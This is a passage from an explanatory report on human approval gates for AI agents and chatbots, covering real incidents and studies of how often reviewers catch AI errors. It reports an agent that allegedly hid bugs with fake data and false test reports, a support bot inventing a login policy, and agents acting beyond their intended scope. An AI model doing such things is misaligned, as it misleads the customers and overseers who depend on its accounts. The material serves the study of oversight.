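In customer service, unlike database work, the output is often a reply to somebody who is waiting. The best-known legal case is the Canadian decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. According to the decision, as quoted by Hedley (2024), Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, used a chatbot on Air Canada's website in November 2022 while looking for a flight. He relied on the chatbot's fare information and later applied for a partial refund, which the airline refused. According to Business Law Today, Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but argued that the correct information was available elsewhere on its site.

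British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled for Moffatt in February 2024. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and it awarded him $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). Air Canada had in effect suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Low, 2024, a reply to Hedley) and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website.

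Nobody at Air Canada approved the answer before Moffatt read it. A person checking every reply against the refund policy could have stopped it, but customers would then have had to wait for replies, as they do with email. The airline could have placed the gate earlier by limiting the chatbot to answers that staff had already approved. This was probably practical in 2022, when many customer service bots still worked from prepared text. It is harder with a current language model, which composes a new answer each time. Staff who approve such a bot for release have seen only some of its answers, and the next customer may ask a question that nobody tested.

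A gate would have suited the Cursor case from April 2025 better, because the replies went out by email. Users of the coding tool were unexpectedly logged out and wrote to customer support. Fortune reported that a reply signed "Sam", an AI bot, described the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new login policy, which did not exist. Some users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions before Michael Truell, a Cursor cofounder, corrected the mistake publicly. According to eWeek, he wrote "We have no such policy" and told users they were free to use Cursor on several machines.

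Customers who write an email generally expect to wait a while, so the company could have kept the bot's replies as drafts until an employee released them. It is less certain that the employee would have stopped this one, because users really were being logged out and a new security policy was a plausible explanation. Someone new to the support team might have assumed that the engineers had forgotten to announce it. But a rule that any claim about company policy must link to the policy would have exposed the problem, because the reply made such a claim and there was no policy to link to.

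Cursor afterwards began labelling AI-written support replies, according to Particle.news' *Cursor AI's Support Bot Hallucination Leads to User Cancellations*. A label lets customers treat the answer with more caution, but it does not stop a false answer from reaching them.

Human editing was already normal practice at Politico, a US political news organisation, but AI output bypassed it. Politico published AI-generated "Live Summaries" during the 2024 Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate, and offered paying subscribers a tool that generated 500-word policy reports. The journalists' union took the company to arbitration, partly because its contract required human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the union's account of the findings, reports that the summaries had appeared prominently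 on the homepage without human editing and outside the normal content system, and that Politico had not corrected their factual errors. It adds that the subscriber reports had also gone out without editorial review and contained "glaring errors".

This summary comes from the side that won. *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'* (Ponsford, 2025) reproduces a statement to staff in which the company's leaders did not contest the findings. They wrote that they respected the decision and would follow through on it.

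An editor would have had a reasonable chance of catching the errors in the Live Summaries, because news organisations already check names, missing context and house style in short texts under time pressure during live events. The policy reports are closer to the chatbot, because each subscriber could produce a new one at any time. Politico did not add an editor to either product. NewsGuild announced in *VICTORY* that the company had agreed to shut down the report tool and not to revive the summaries.

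### Harm that happens during the run

A reviewer who looks at the finished work in the morning cannot undo what the agent did overnight to produce it. Suppose the clothing shop's agent reads customer emails to learn which words people use for the jackets. If the model runs on another company's servers, the text of those emails leaves the shop as soon as the agent reads it, even if the product manager rejects all 4,000 descriptions the next day. Replit's separation of databases has the same limit. An agent with read-only access to live data cannot delete it, but could still copy a customer's address somewhere it doesn't belong.

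A gate also doesn't stop an agent from spending money while it prepares a draft. Suppose the shop lets its agent use a translation service that charges two cents a page, and the agent translates 4,000 one-page descriptions into five languages for $400. If a fault makes the agent run the job ten times before morning, the shop owes $4,000, even though the catalogue in the staging area may look perfect. The agent could also place a test order with a supplier to compare delivery times. The shop may regard the order as part of a draft, but the supplier will fill it.

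The useful controls here restrict what the agent can do during the run. The shop can give the agent a copy of the customer emails with names and addresses removed, set a spending limit with the translation service, and allow network connections only to sites the job requires. Calls that commit money or send data to someone else can have their own gates, though an unattended run will then stop there until morning. Agents can also act outside the area their operators intended, a problem OpenAI discusses in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). Reviewing the finished output does not prevent this.

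### Faults that look right in the staging area

A gate delays the false "waterproof" claims but may not stop them, because nothing on the review page shows that the jackets let in water after an hour of heavy rain. Such faults are even harder to see if the agent also supplies the evidence. Before the deletion at Replit became widely known, Lemkin had complained that the agent covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports and gave false information about its unit tests, which are small automated checks on parts of a program. The published reports do not include an independent check of his account. A reviewer who sees "all tests passed" will usually look less closely, so a separate service should run the tests and report the result, and the agent should not be able to write that line.

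An independent source can be wrong too. If a second Amazon engineer had checked the AI tool's advice against the internal wiki, he or she would have found that the two agreed. The same could happen in the shop if its product database lists the jackets as waterproof because someone typed the wrong code. To catch the error, the product manager would need to ask the manufacturer or find the test certificate, and he will not do that for 4,000 products. The next section covers measurements of how often reviewers notice faulty output in practice.

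### Faults that appear only after release

Some faults do not appear in the staging area. Truell attributed the logouts that started the Cursor affair to a security update. According to Particle.news, the cause was a race condition, a fault that depends on which of two operations finishes first, and it appeared on slow connections. Nothing suggests that an AI wrote the update, but whoever wrote it, a reviewer testing it on a fast office network would probably have seen no problem.

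A reviewer can also easily miss rare faults because they make so few attempts. Suppose a change to the shop's website breaks one visit in 2,000. A reviewer who tries the new version 50 times has about a 2.5% chance of seeing the fault. If the site gets 20,000 visits a day, around ten customers will run into it on the first day.

Companies often deal with this by showing a change to a small share of visitors first. This limits the damage, but the trial may need to run longer than expected. If the shop shows the new version to 5% of its visitors for a day, the 1,000 visits give only about a 40% chance that the fault occurs at all. A longer trial helps, as does automatic monitoring that does not rely on customer complaints. Both are controls on the release, not part of the approval, but the approver can require them by approving the release for 5% of visitors and deciding about the other 95%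 later.

Heavy load causes similar trouble. Longer descriptions may work well when one product manager is reading them but severely slow the search server during a Saturday sale. Engineers can simulate many visitors in a staging environment, but they have to guess what the visitors will do.

Some actions can't be undone, such as the shop's email to 12,000 customers, so even finding the error quickly after release is too late. Correcting information can also come too late if somebody has already acted on it. Air Canada told Moffatt it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but he had already paid for his flight.

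The shop can sometimes make the action recoverable. Railway did this by delaying a previously immediate deletion by 48 hours. An email system can hold a message for an hour after approval, or send it to 500 customers and wait a day before sending the rest, so that a mistake caught in that time reaches 500 people instead of 12,000. Approval deserves the most care for actions that allow neither method, such as a large bank transfer to a new recipient.

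The table sorts these failures by what happens to them at a human gate that the agent has no way around.

| Type of failure | Contained? | What contains it, or what else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes or overwrites live data | Yes | The agent's account has no write access to the live system, so the damage stays in the staging area |
| The agent confuses the live and test environments | Yes | Credentials that work only in the test environment |
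| A destructive step is plainly visible in the proposed change | Usually | A dry run or list of changes that a second person reads before approval |
| A change to a database's structure carries over at publishing | Only if the reviewer notices it | A dry run on the structure of the live database |
| The output is false but looks right | Only until approval | The reviewer, with evidence that the agent did not produce |
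| A bot gives a customer a wrong answer | Only if the company holds replies as drafts | A draft queue; for live chat, a fixed set of approved answers |
| A person acts on an agent's bad advice | Not by a gate on the agent alone | A gate on all changes to the system, and limits on how far one change can reach |
| The agent reads or sends out private data | No | Limits on what the agent can read and which sites it can contact |
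| The agent spends money or calls outside services | No | Spending limits, or a separate gate on those calls |
| The agent destroys other work in the staging area | No | A separate copy for the agent, and backups that it cannot reach |
| The fault appears only with real users or heavy load | No | Gradual release, monitoring and a quick way back to the old version |
| The approved action is wrong and nobody can recall it | Only until approval | The reviewer; a waiting period or a small first batch where possible |

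## How often do human reviewers catch AI errors?

In most experiments where researchers know which AI outputs are faulty, human reviewers catch fewer than half of the faults. The catch rate, the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer stops or corrects, ranges from about 14% in an experiment with software testers to 83% in one with emergency doctors. But the 83% comes from a single invented passage that six doctors each had a chance to delete.

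A company can't easily work out its catch rate from its records, because most of the faults its reviewers missed have gone unnoticed. Researchers instead plant faults or have experts check the output separately. Ideally they also count false rejections, meaning sound outputs that a reviewer stops, because a product manager who rejected every description would catch all 40 false claims about rain jackets but leave the shop with nothing to publish.

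### Doctors who approve drafts

A doctor who answers patients from AI drafts acts as a human gate, because the patient sees a reply only after the doctor edits or approves it. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, more than 100 health systems use generative AI to help with clinicians' inboxes.

Biro and colleagues simulated a patient-message inbox for a study in *npj Digital Medicine* (2025), which PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington each received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed them. On average, the physicians missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Each error was missed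 by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four.

Three of the four errors described in Medical Economics were a typo in a medication name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination and a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. In the fourth case, a child had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, but the draft gave general advice about stomach viruses, and only five physicians flagged the error.

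Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. At least 13 physicians missed each error and at most nine left the draft untouched, so at least four must have edited each faulty draft but left the error in. Those reviews would have looked careful in an approval log that recorded edits.

The physicians' own impressions were a poor guide too. Afterwards, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. The study is small, with only four errors and no real patients at risk. All 20 physicians worked from AI drafts, so the study can't show how many mistakes they would have made writing the replies themselves.

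O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) give a much more favourable figure in *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare. They write that human review makes a meaningful difference and that it reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This would be strong evidence for human gates if one doctor's check had produced the whole reduction.

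The original study, *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), examined 217 notes that 144 physicians dictated in 2016 at two American health care organisations. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own careful transcription of every recording and compared it with the note at each stage.

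The percentages are shares of notes with at least one error that could plausibly affect the patient's care. The software left such errors in 138 notes (63.6%). The number fell to 32 (14.7%) after the transcriptionists edited the notes and to 17 (7.8%) after the physicians signed them. The transcriptionists therefore account for 106 of the 121-note reduction. They were paid to correct the text, while the physician's final check is much closer to what happens at a human gate. That check reduced the number of notes with such errors by about 47%, which is useful but much smaller than the overall fall from 63.6% to 7.8%.

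Some physicians may not have read their notes at all. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave a conspicuous blank for the physician to fill in. Zhou and colleagues found 16 signed notes that still contained these blanks. In three instances, the missing word was clinically significant.

But even people whose only task is to find errors miss some. When two of the researchers' annotators independently marked errors in the same 33 notes, each missed about 22% of those the other found. Most of the errors that only one annotator found were minor changes to ordinary English words.

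These results are dated, because the software of 2016 mostly made speech recognition errors. One signed note, for example, recorded a "grown mass" where the physician had said "groin mass". A current language model is more likely to write a fluent sentence about something that never happened, or to leave something out. O'Kane and colleagues suggest that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, since the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. The simulated inbox results fit this only loosely, because 15 of the 20 physicians failed to flag the ketoacidosis case, but at least 13 also missed the typo, which was on the screen.

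A more recent study had a better result with an invented passage. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that drafts the notes doctors write when a patient leaves the emergency department. Six emergency physicians at a hospital in Seoul wrote notes for 50 cases without AI help. After an hour's break, they edited AI drafts for the same cases in a different order.

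The researchers checked all 50 drafts and found one that described procedures nobody had performed, including putting on a splint. Five of the six physicians removed the passage, and the least experienced one left it in. The test was fairly realistic in that nobody had planted the error and the other 49 drafts contained no fabrications.

The test was less realistic in another way, because each physician had just written up the same patient by hand, so a splint that wasn't in the record should have stood out. A reviewer at a gate normally sees the case for the first time when the draft arrives. A single error is also very little evidence. Even if the six physicians were typical of emergency doctors, the true catch rate for this passage could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%, and a different fabricated detail might have been easier or harder to spot.

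The drafts also left something out in six cases. Song and colleagues did not report whether the physicians restored these items when editing, but they found that 21 of the 36 relevant notes physicians had written by hand omitted the same item. This suggests that many of the omissions were unimportant, or at least that doctors working alone would often have made them too.

The physicians' edits did not make the notes more accurate overall. Three other emergency doctors, who didn't know which version they were reading, rated correctness at 4.45 out of 5 for the raw drafts, 4.38 for the edited versions and 4.20 for the handwritten notes. Editing did make the notes more concise. The difference in correctness between the drafts and the edited notes was small, and it was no longer significant when Song and colleagues counted only each rater's first look at a case. The raters also often disagreed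 about correctness. Still, a reviewer can remove a serious fault without improving the average quality.

### Catching faults without rejecting good work

A catch rate is hard to interpret without the number of false rejections. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured both. The paper's AI system, also called EduPanel, scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on aspects such as factual accuracy, use of examples and pacing. Twelve experts with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, first scored 12 videos without seeing the AI's scores or reasons. They were then shown these and rated how much they agreed with each.

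The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the original. They dropped eight of these replacements because the experts' consensus was unclear or the error could not be checked from the video alone, which left 26. The experts knew the AI could be wrong and had been told to verify its scores, but nobody told them about the planted errors.

The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, meaning that they disagreed or strongly disagreed with the score. They also raised a false alarm on 10% of the AI's correct scores. The catch rate rose with the size of the error, from 29% when the planted score was two points off to 41% at three points and 55% at four, the largest error possible on a five-point scale.

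If the clothing shop's product manager did equally well on the 4,000 new descriptions, he would catch about 18 of the 40 false "waterproof" claims and let 22 go live. He would also flag about 396 of the 3,960 correct descriptions. Someone would have to sort through all the flags, and only about one in 23 would point to a real fault. When faults are rare, even a 10% false-alarm rate can produce far more wasted checks than useful ones.

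The experts had some advantages over an ordinary reviewer. They had committed to a score before they saw the AI's, and the researchers had kept only errors that a viewer could verify. But teaching quality is partly a matter of taste, and more open to debate than a factual claim about a jacket. The experts' blind scores agreed only moderately with one another, so some apparent misses may reflect differences of opinion.

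Dong and colleagues also report that the experts often recognised a bad AI score without changing their own. This was usually the right response. For example, an expert who gave a video a 4 and then saw a planted score of 1 was usually right to keep the 4. The experts revised their score in 21% of the 312 cases with a planted error, and about one in six of those revisions moved towards the planted score, so the planted errors misled them only about 11 times.

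### Reviewers who know less than the AI

One video in the same study explained meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, but its narrator placed DNA copying in the wrong phase. EduPanel flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge. A company faces the same difficulty when it uses an AI agent for work that none of its staff could do well.

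Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this situation directly in *Confirmation bias*. In their first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants guessed, discussed the question with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then gave a final answer. They knew the model was right most of the time but not always. Its own answers to each participant's questions, which the researchers had collected beforehand, were right three times out of four.

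The participants finished with 71% of their answers correct, but they would have scored 75% if they had accepted all the model's answers. The human check made the result slightly worse, and the difference was statistically significant.

Splitting the answers by whether the model was right helps explain why. Each of the 192 participants received one wrong model answer, and they gave the right answer in 72 of these cases, a catch rate of 37.5%. Tossing a coin would have reached 50%. In the other 576 cases, where the model was right, the overall score implies that participants ended up without the correct answer about 18% of the time. That is roughly 103 correct answers lost, more than the 72 errors they corrected.

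Even the 37.5% figure overstates how often reviewers caught the model's errors. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which the participant reached the correct answer despite the model's wrong one. In 20 of them, the model had changed its position and supported the correct answer during the conversation, so the participant had no error to catch. In another 12, the participant seems to have succeeded by accident, by already knowing the answer, or by breaking the rules and asking someone else. In the remaining 40, about 21% of the 192, participants drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together by careful questioning.

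The participants spent a median of about seven minutes on each question and could not look anything up, so more time and better sources might have helped. In the second experiment, which provided both, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, for at least $840. For each question, the freelancers read an answer written by GPT-4 and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received AI-written suggestions for what to check.

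The freelancers with the suggestions scored 73% and those without them scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither group did better than the model alone. Their research took nearly 1,700 hours if everyone used the full 20 minutes. Both groups became more confident in the AI's answers after the research, including the wrong ones.

These experiments used models from 2023, and the researchers deliberately chose questions the participants were unlikely to be able to answer. The results show what can happen when reviewers lack the relevant knowledge, not how well a typical reviewer does. A contract lawyer would presumably have done much better on the contract questions.

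Earlier research fits this interpretation. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. They concluded that the participants had probably contributed knowledge the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. They also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of 106 experiments on people working with AI. The combination did better than either alone on tasks where people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better.

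So at the shop, the product manager's knowledge matters as much as his diligence. If the agent had also translated the descriptions into Finnish and he couldn't read it, his approval would add very little.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

The largest experiment is about permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with 1,053 testers hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study and approved or refused Claude Code's requests as they appeared. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

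Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, an AI model that decides which actions to allow in the product's "auto mode". The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%).

The classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier had allowed. Adding human review to the classifier would therefore have raised the number of dangerous commands blocked from 937 to 943. The testers caught about 5% of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, which is even lower than their catch rate for dangerous commands overall.

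The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Repetition may well explain the drop. But Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If it did not, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start.

Anthropic published the experiment to explain why it was making auto mode the default on several of its plans, so it had an interest in the outcome. It also chose which commands counted as dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which could have made them more careful than usual. But they were not working on their own projects, and developers might look harder at a command that would delete their own files.

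Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, but its data show that ordinary users refuse 3% of permission prompts in Claude Code, and most prompts are probably safe. If the testers refused harmless commands about as often, a clearly dangerous command raised their refusal rate by only about ten percentage points.

These results do not transfer directly to a gate, because a tester in the middle of a task wants to keep going, while a reviewer's task is to judge finished work. This difference could matter, since users reject 39% of the plans they are shown for approval, according to Anthropic's own data. A rejected plan is not necessarily faulty, because people also reject plans when they change their minds or want something done differently. Even so, the same group of users can be much less compliant when they have something larger to judge.

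Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

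This comparison uses real work, but it is weak evidence about human reviewers. Users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval on because their work was risky. Some of the harmful actions may never have triggered an approval prompt, since about half of active command-line users had created a standing rule that lets certain commands run without one.

The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flagged. As an invented example, suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions and six in each went seriously wrong. If the system flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6% and 2.4%, even though both modes were equally safe. Anthropic does not report how often the system flags sessions in each mode, so nobody outside the company can rule this out. Anthropic still recommends that people review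 Claude's actions when Claude makes high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

### Code and court filings

We can't infer a catch rate for pull requests from the Anthropic experiment, because a command that deletes files is easier to judge than several hundred lines of new code. In OpenAI's 2024 work, people inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and paid reviewers then looked for them. OpenAI reported that a model trained to criticise code found more bugs than the human reviewers did. The test used AI systems that are now well out of date, and it doesn't show how many bugs a programmer would catch in a colleague's pull request, where she knows the program and will be affected by any bugs she misses.

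Human review can fail completely even when the reviewer has a professional duty to check the work and faces a possible penalty for errors. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. A lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for its contents, and invented cases are among the easiest AI errors to catch, because looking them up takes only a few minutes.

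Court filings that cite invented cases can't show how often lawyers catch AI errors. Calculating a rate requires knowing how many lawyers found an invented case in a draft and deleted it, and those lawyers have no reason to tell anyone. Courts also don't normally learn which filings were written with AI. A growing list of embarrassing filings could mean that lawyers are checking less, or only that more of them are using AI and more opponents are looking up the citations. The Air Canada and Cursor cases also lack the counts needed to calculate a rate.

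### The catch rates compared

The table includes the share of items that were faulty in each study, because a catch rate measured where errors are common may not apply where they are rare. The catch rates for the dictated notes and the first *Confirmation bias* experiment are calculated from the published counts and scores, as are that experiment's false rejections.

| Study | Who reviewed | What they reviewed | Share of faulty items | Catch rate | False rejections |
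|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues, as summarised by PcMED Project | 20 primary care physicians | AI-drafted replies to patients | 4 of 18 (22%) | About 33% | No figure |
| Zhou and colleagues, first check | Professional transcriptionists | Notes from speech-recognition software | 138 of 217 (64%) | About 77% of faulty notes | No figure |
| Zhou and colleagues, second check | The physicians who signed | The same notes after the transcriptionists' corrections | 32 of 217 (15%) | About 47% of faulty notes | No figure |
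| Song and colleagues | 6 emergency physicians | AI-drafted discharge notes | 1 of 50 with an invention (2%) | 5 of 6 physicians (83%) | No figure |
| Dong and colleagues | 12 experts with teaching experience | AI scores for teaching videos | 26 of the 106 analysed (25%) | 44% | 10% |
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | 192 people without specialist knowledge | AI answers to specialist questions | 1 of 4 (25%) | 37.5%, or about 21% through their own questioning | About 18% |
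| Recchia and colleagues, second experiment | 106 freelancers with time for research | AI answers to specialist questions | 1 in 4 (25%) | No separate figure; 73–74% of final answers correct, against 75% for the AI alone | No figure |
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | Permission prompts during coding tasks | One dangerous command per session | 13.6% | No figure |

The rows can't be used to rank professions because the studies differed in their tasks and in what counted as catching an error. Physicians had to remove an error from the text, while experts watching teaching videos only had to disagree with a score. In the first *Confirmation bias* experiment, people chose between two answers, so guessing would have caught half of the errors. Dictated notes counted as fixed only when no clinically significant error remained. The figures for these notes are net changes, since physicians can also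 add mistakes while editing.

The errors differed at least as much as the reviewers did. Five of six emergency physicians deleted a draft's mention of a splint that nobody had applied, but only five of 20 primary care physicians noticed that a draft attributed ketoacidosis to a stomach bug. The emergency physicians had written up the same cases by hand that day, which may explain much of the difference. An average of the catch rates would therefore not describe any actual reviewer. The product manager is probably most like the primary care physicians, who were also competent people approving drafts in their own field. But more than one in five of their drafts contained an error, compared with only one in 100 of his descriptions.

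## Why do reviewers miss errors that they could have seen?

Reviewers often miss errors that they know enough to recognise. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulated inbox presumably knew the signs of ketoacidosis, but most let through a reply about stomach viruses. Trust in the machine, long runs of good output, repeated requests, the nature of the error and distance from the work can all contribute. These factors usually act together, and few experiments separate them.

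### Trust in the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on this bias and on complacency, which is monitoring an automated system too little. People became complacent when they had several things to do at once and their manual tasks competed with the automated one for attention, as is the case for most people who review AI output between meetings.

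Automation bias can make a reviewer follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The product manager might approve "waterproof" because the agent wrote it, or skip a description because the automated checks didn't flag it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. If they are right, telling the product manager to be careful won't help much.

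Their review predates today's language models, and more recent findings are mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) examined studies of AI systems that help people analyse data and make decisions, many of which explain their recommendations. Nine studies found automation bias and four did not. The count of nine is approximate because it includes one study twice and the survey's own breakdown adds up to ten.

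Five of the studies that found the bias recruited crowd workers, who earn money by doing many small tasks online, and asked them questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. A crowd worker who agrees with the AI loses nothing and finishes sooner. The evidence for the bias was much weaker or absent when experts worked on tasks from their own jobs. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that a lack of incentive could explain much of the bias in the other studies.

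This is plausible, but the experts also knew more about their tasks, so the comparison can't separate motivation from knowledge. A familiar task doesn't guarantee good checking either, since Biro and colleagues' physicians missed errors while answering the kind of message they answer at work. Ziadeh and Knoche also report that people rely more on an AI if they see its recommendation before forming their own view. Reviewers at a human gate normally work in that order, starting from the finished draft.

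*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants judged from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where they could check the aircraft against a guide, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%.

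Those percentages are low partly because they include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the rates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, according to the paper's statistical model. Even these may understate how readily people accepted wrong advice. The number of trials suggests that Kahn and colleagues counted every easy round with AI advice, including rounds where a participant had already chosen the same wrong answer and so had nothing to switch. Their finding that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials is hard to interpret for the same reason, since some of those participants may have been right from the start.

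The cadets' advantage may not contradict Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about training, because training may not explain it. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI probably helped, but say they cannot prove it. The groups also differed in other ways. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public only 52%, which is close to guessing, although the statistical model adjusts for this. The cadets also took part in 2025, three years after the public.

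The cadets responded more sensibly than the public to information about the adviser. They changed their answer in 8.5% of trials when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively trained and tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the public. Trusting a well-tested system more than an untested one is not automation bias, provided the reviewer still checks enough to notice when the well-tested one is wrong.

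### Long runs without a fault

People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this in 2005 with a simulated baggage check. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the targets when half the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The targets were no harder to see. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers. It also reports that drivers are less likely to notice a hazard when hazards become rare, and that researchers have found the effect difficult to reduce.

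Reviewers may miss errors out of habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes how a person who has answered "nothing there" many times in a row starts to give that answer faster, sometimes before finishing the search. Reviewers' attention may also drift. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention.

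Both could easily happen to the product manager. Only one in 100 of the new descriptions is wrong, and the wrong ones are all for rain jackets. If the catalogue lists boots, tents and fleeces first, he may read 2,500 correct descriptions before he reaches a wrong one. After so many correct descriptions, he has good reason to speed up. Reading less closely is sensible if the remaining errors are trivial, but he can't know that in advance.

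*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same effect outside luggage and X-rays, in people who label data for AI systems that detect rare events. As targets became rarer, the labellers missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. In one experiment, individual labellers missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of the items contained one. Combining several people's judgments reduced errors in most conditions but not in that one. If each person is more likely than not to miss a target, a majority vote will usually miss it too.

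Those labellers were not checking an AI's work. There may be an experiment that varies how often AI drafts contain errors and measures how many of them human reviewers catch, but none has turned up. The nearest test, *Counting the Bandages* (2026), used an AI reviewer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked AI-written briefs on the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. It could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and the experimenters counted its look-ups. When they told it the true error rate, it checked more as that rate rose. The paper warns that this is not direct evidence about people.

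There is also a hint of this effect of rarity in older research on automation. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. It would therefore be surprising if reviewers of AI drafts were exempt, but the size of the effect at a human gate is unknown. A rare fault in a draft may be even easier to miss than a knife in a baggage scan, because the fault can take almost any form, while a screener knows roughly what a knife looks like on the screen.

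### Requests that keep coming

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click by reflex. But most prompts are probably harmless, so the approval rate can't show whether users are paying attention.

Suppose that two prompts in 1,000 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would refuse only those two and approve 99.8%, more than actual users do. A developer who refuses both, along with 28 prompts for harmless commands she doesn't want, approves 97%. A developer who refuses 30 prompts at random also approves 97%, but he will approve both dangerous ones about 94% of the time. A company that monitors only its reviewers' approval rates could not tell these two developers apart.

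Users' settings are better evidence that they are tired of being asked for permission. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either used a mode that skips the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Among active command-line users, 43% have a rule that lets the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice is much the same as allowing every command. Some of these choices are reasonable, since a developer on a disposable test machine has little to lose. But many people who formally have the power to refuse a command have turned off the prompts that would let them do so.

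Reasons other than fatigue could also explain why the same users reject 39% of plans but so few prompts. A plan usually arrives before the agent has changed anything, so refusing it wastes little work, and the developer already has an opinion about its subject. A permission prompt interrupts work in progress, and refusing it makes the developer wait longer. Users also see far fewer plans than prompts.

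Repetition itself probably causes some missed errors. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, cites earlier research in which people paid less attention to repeated warnings over time. It lists the same effect for agents' requests as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

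A gate can recreate this problem even though the reviewer is judging finished work. If the shop's review page shows one description at a time, each with an approve button, the product manager has to click 4,000 times. He is in much the same position as a developer answering prompts, but with far more of them.

### Missing facts and fluent mistakes

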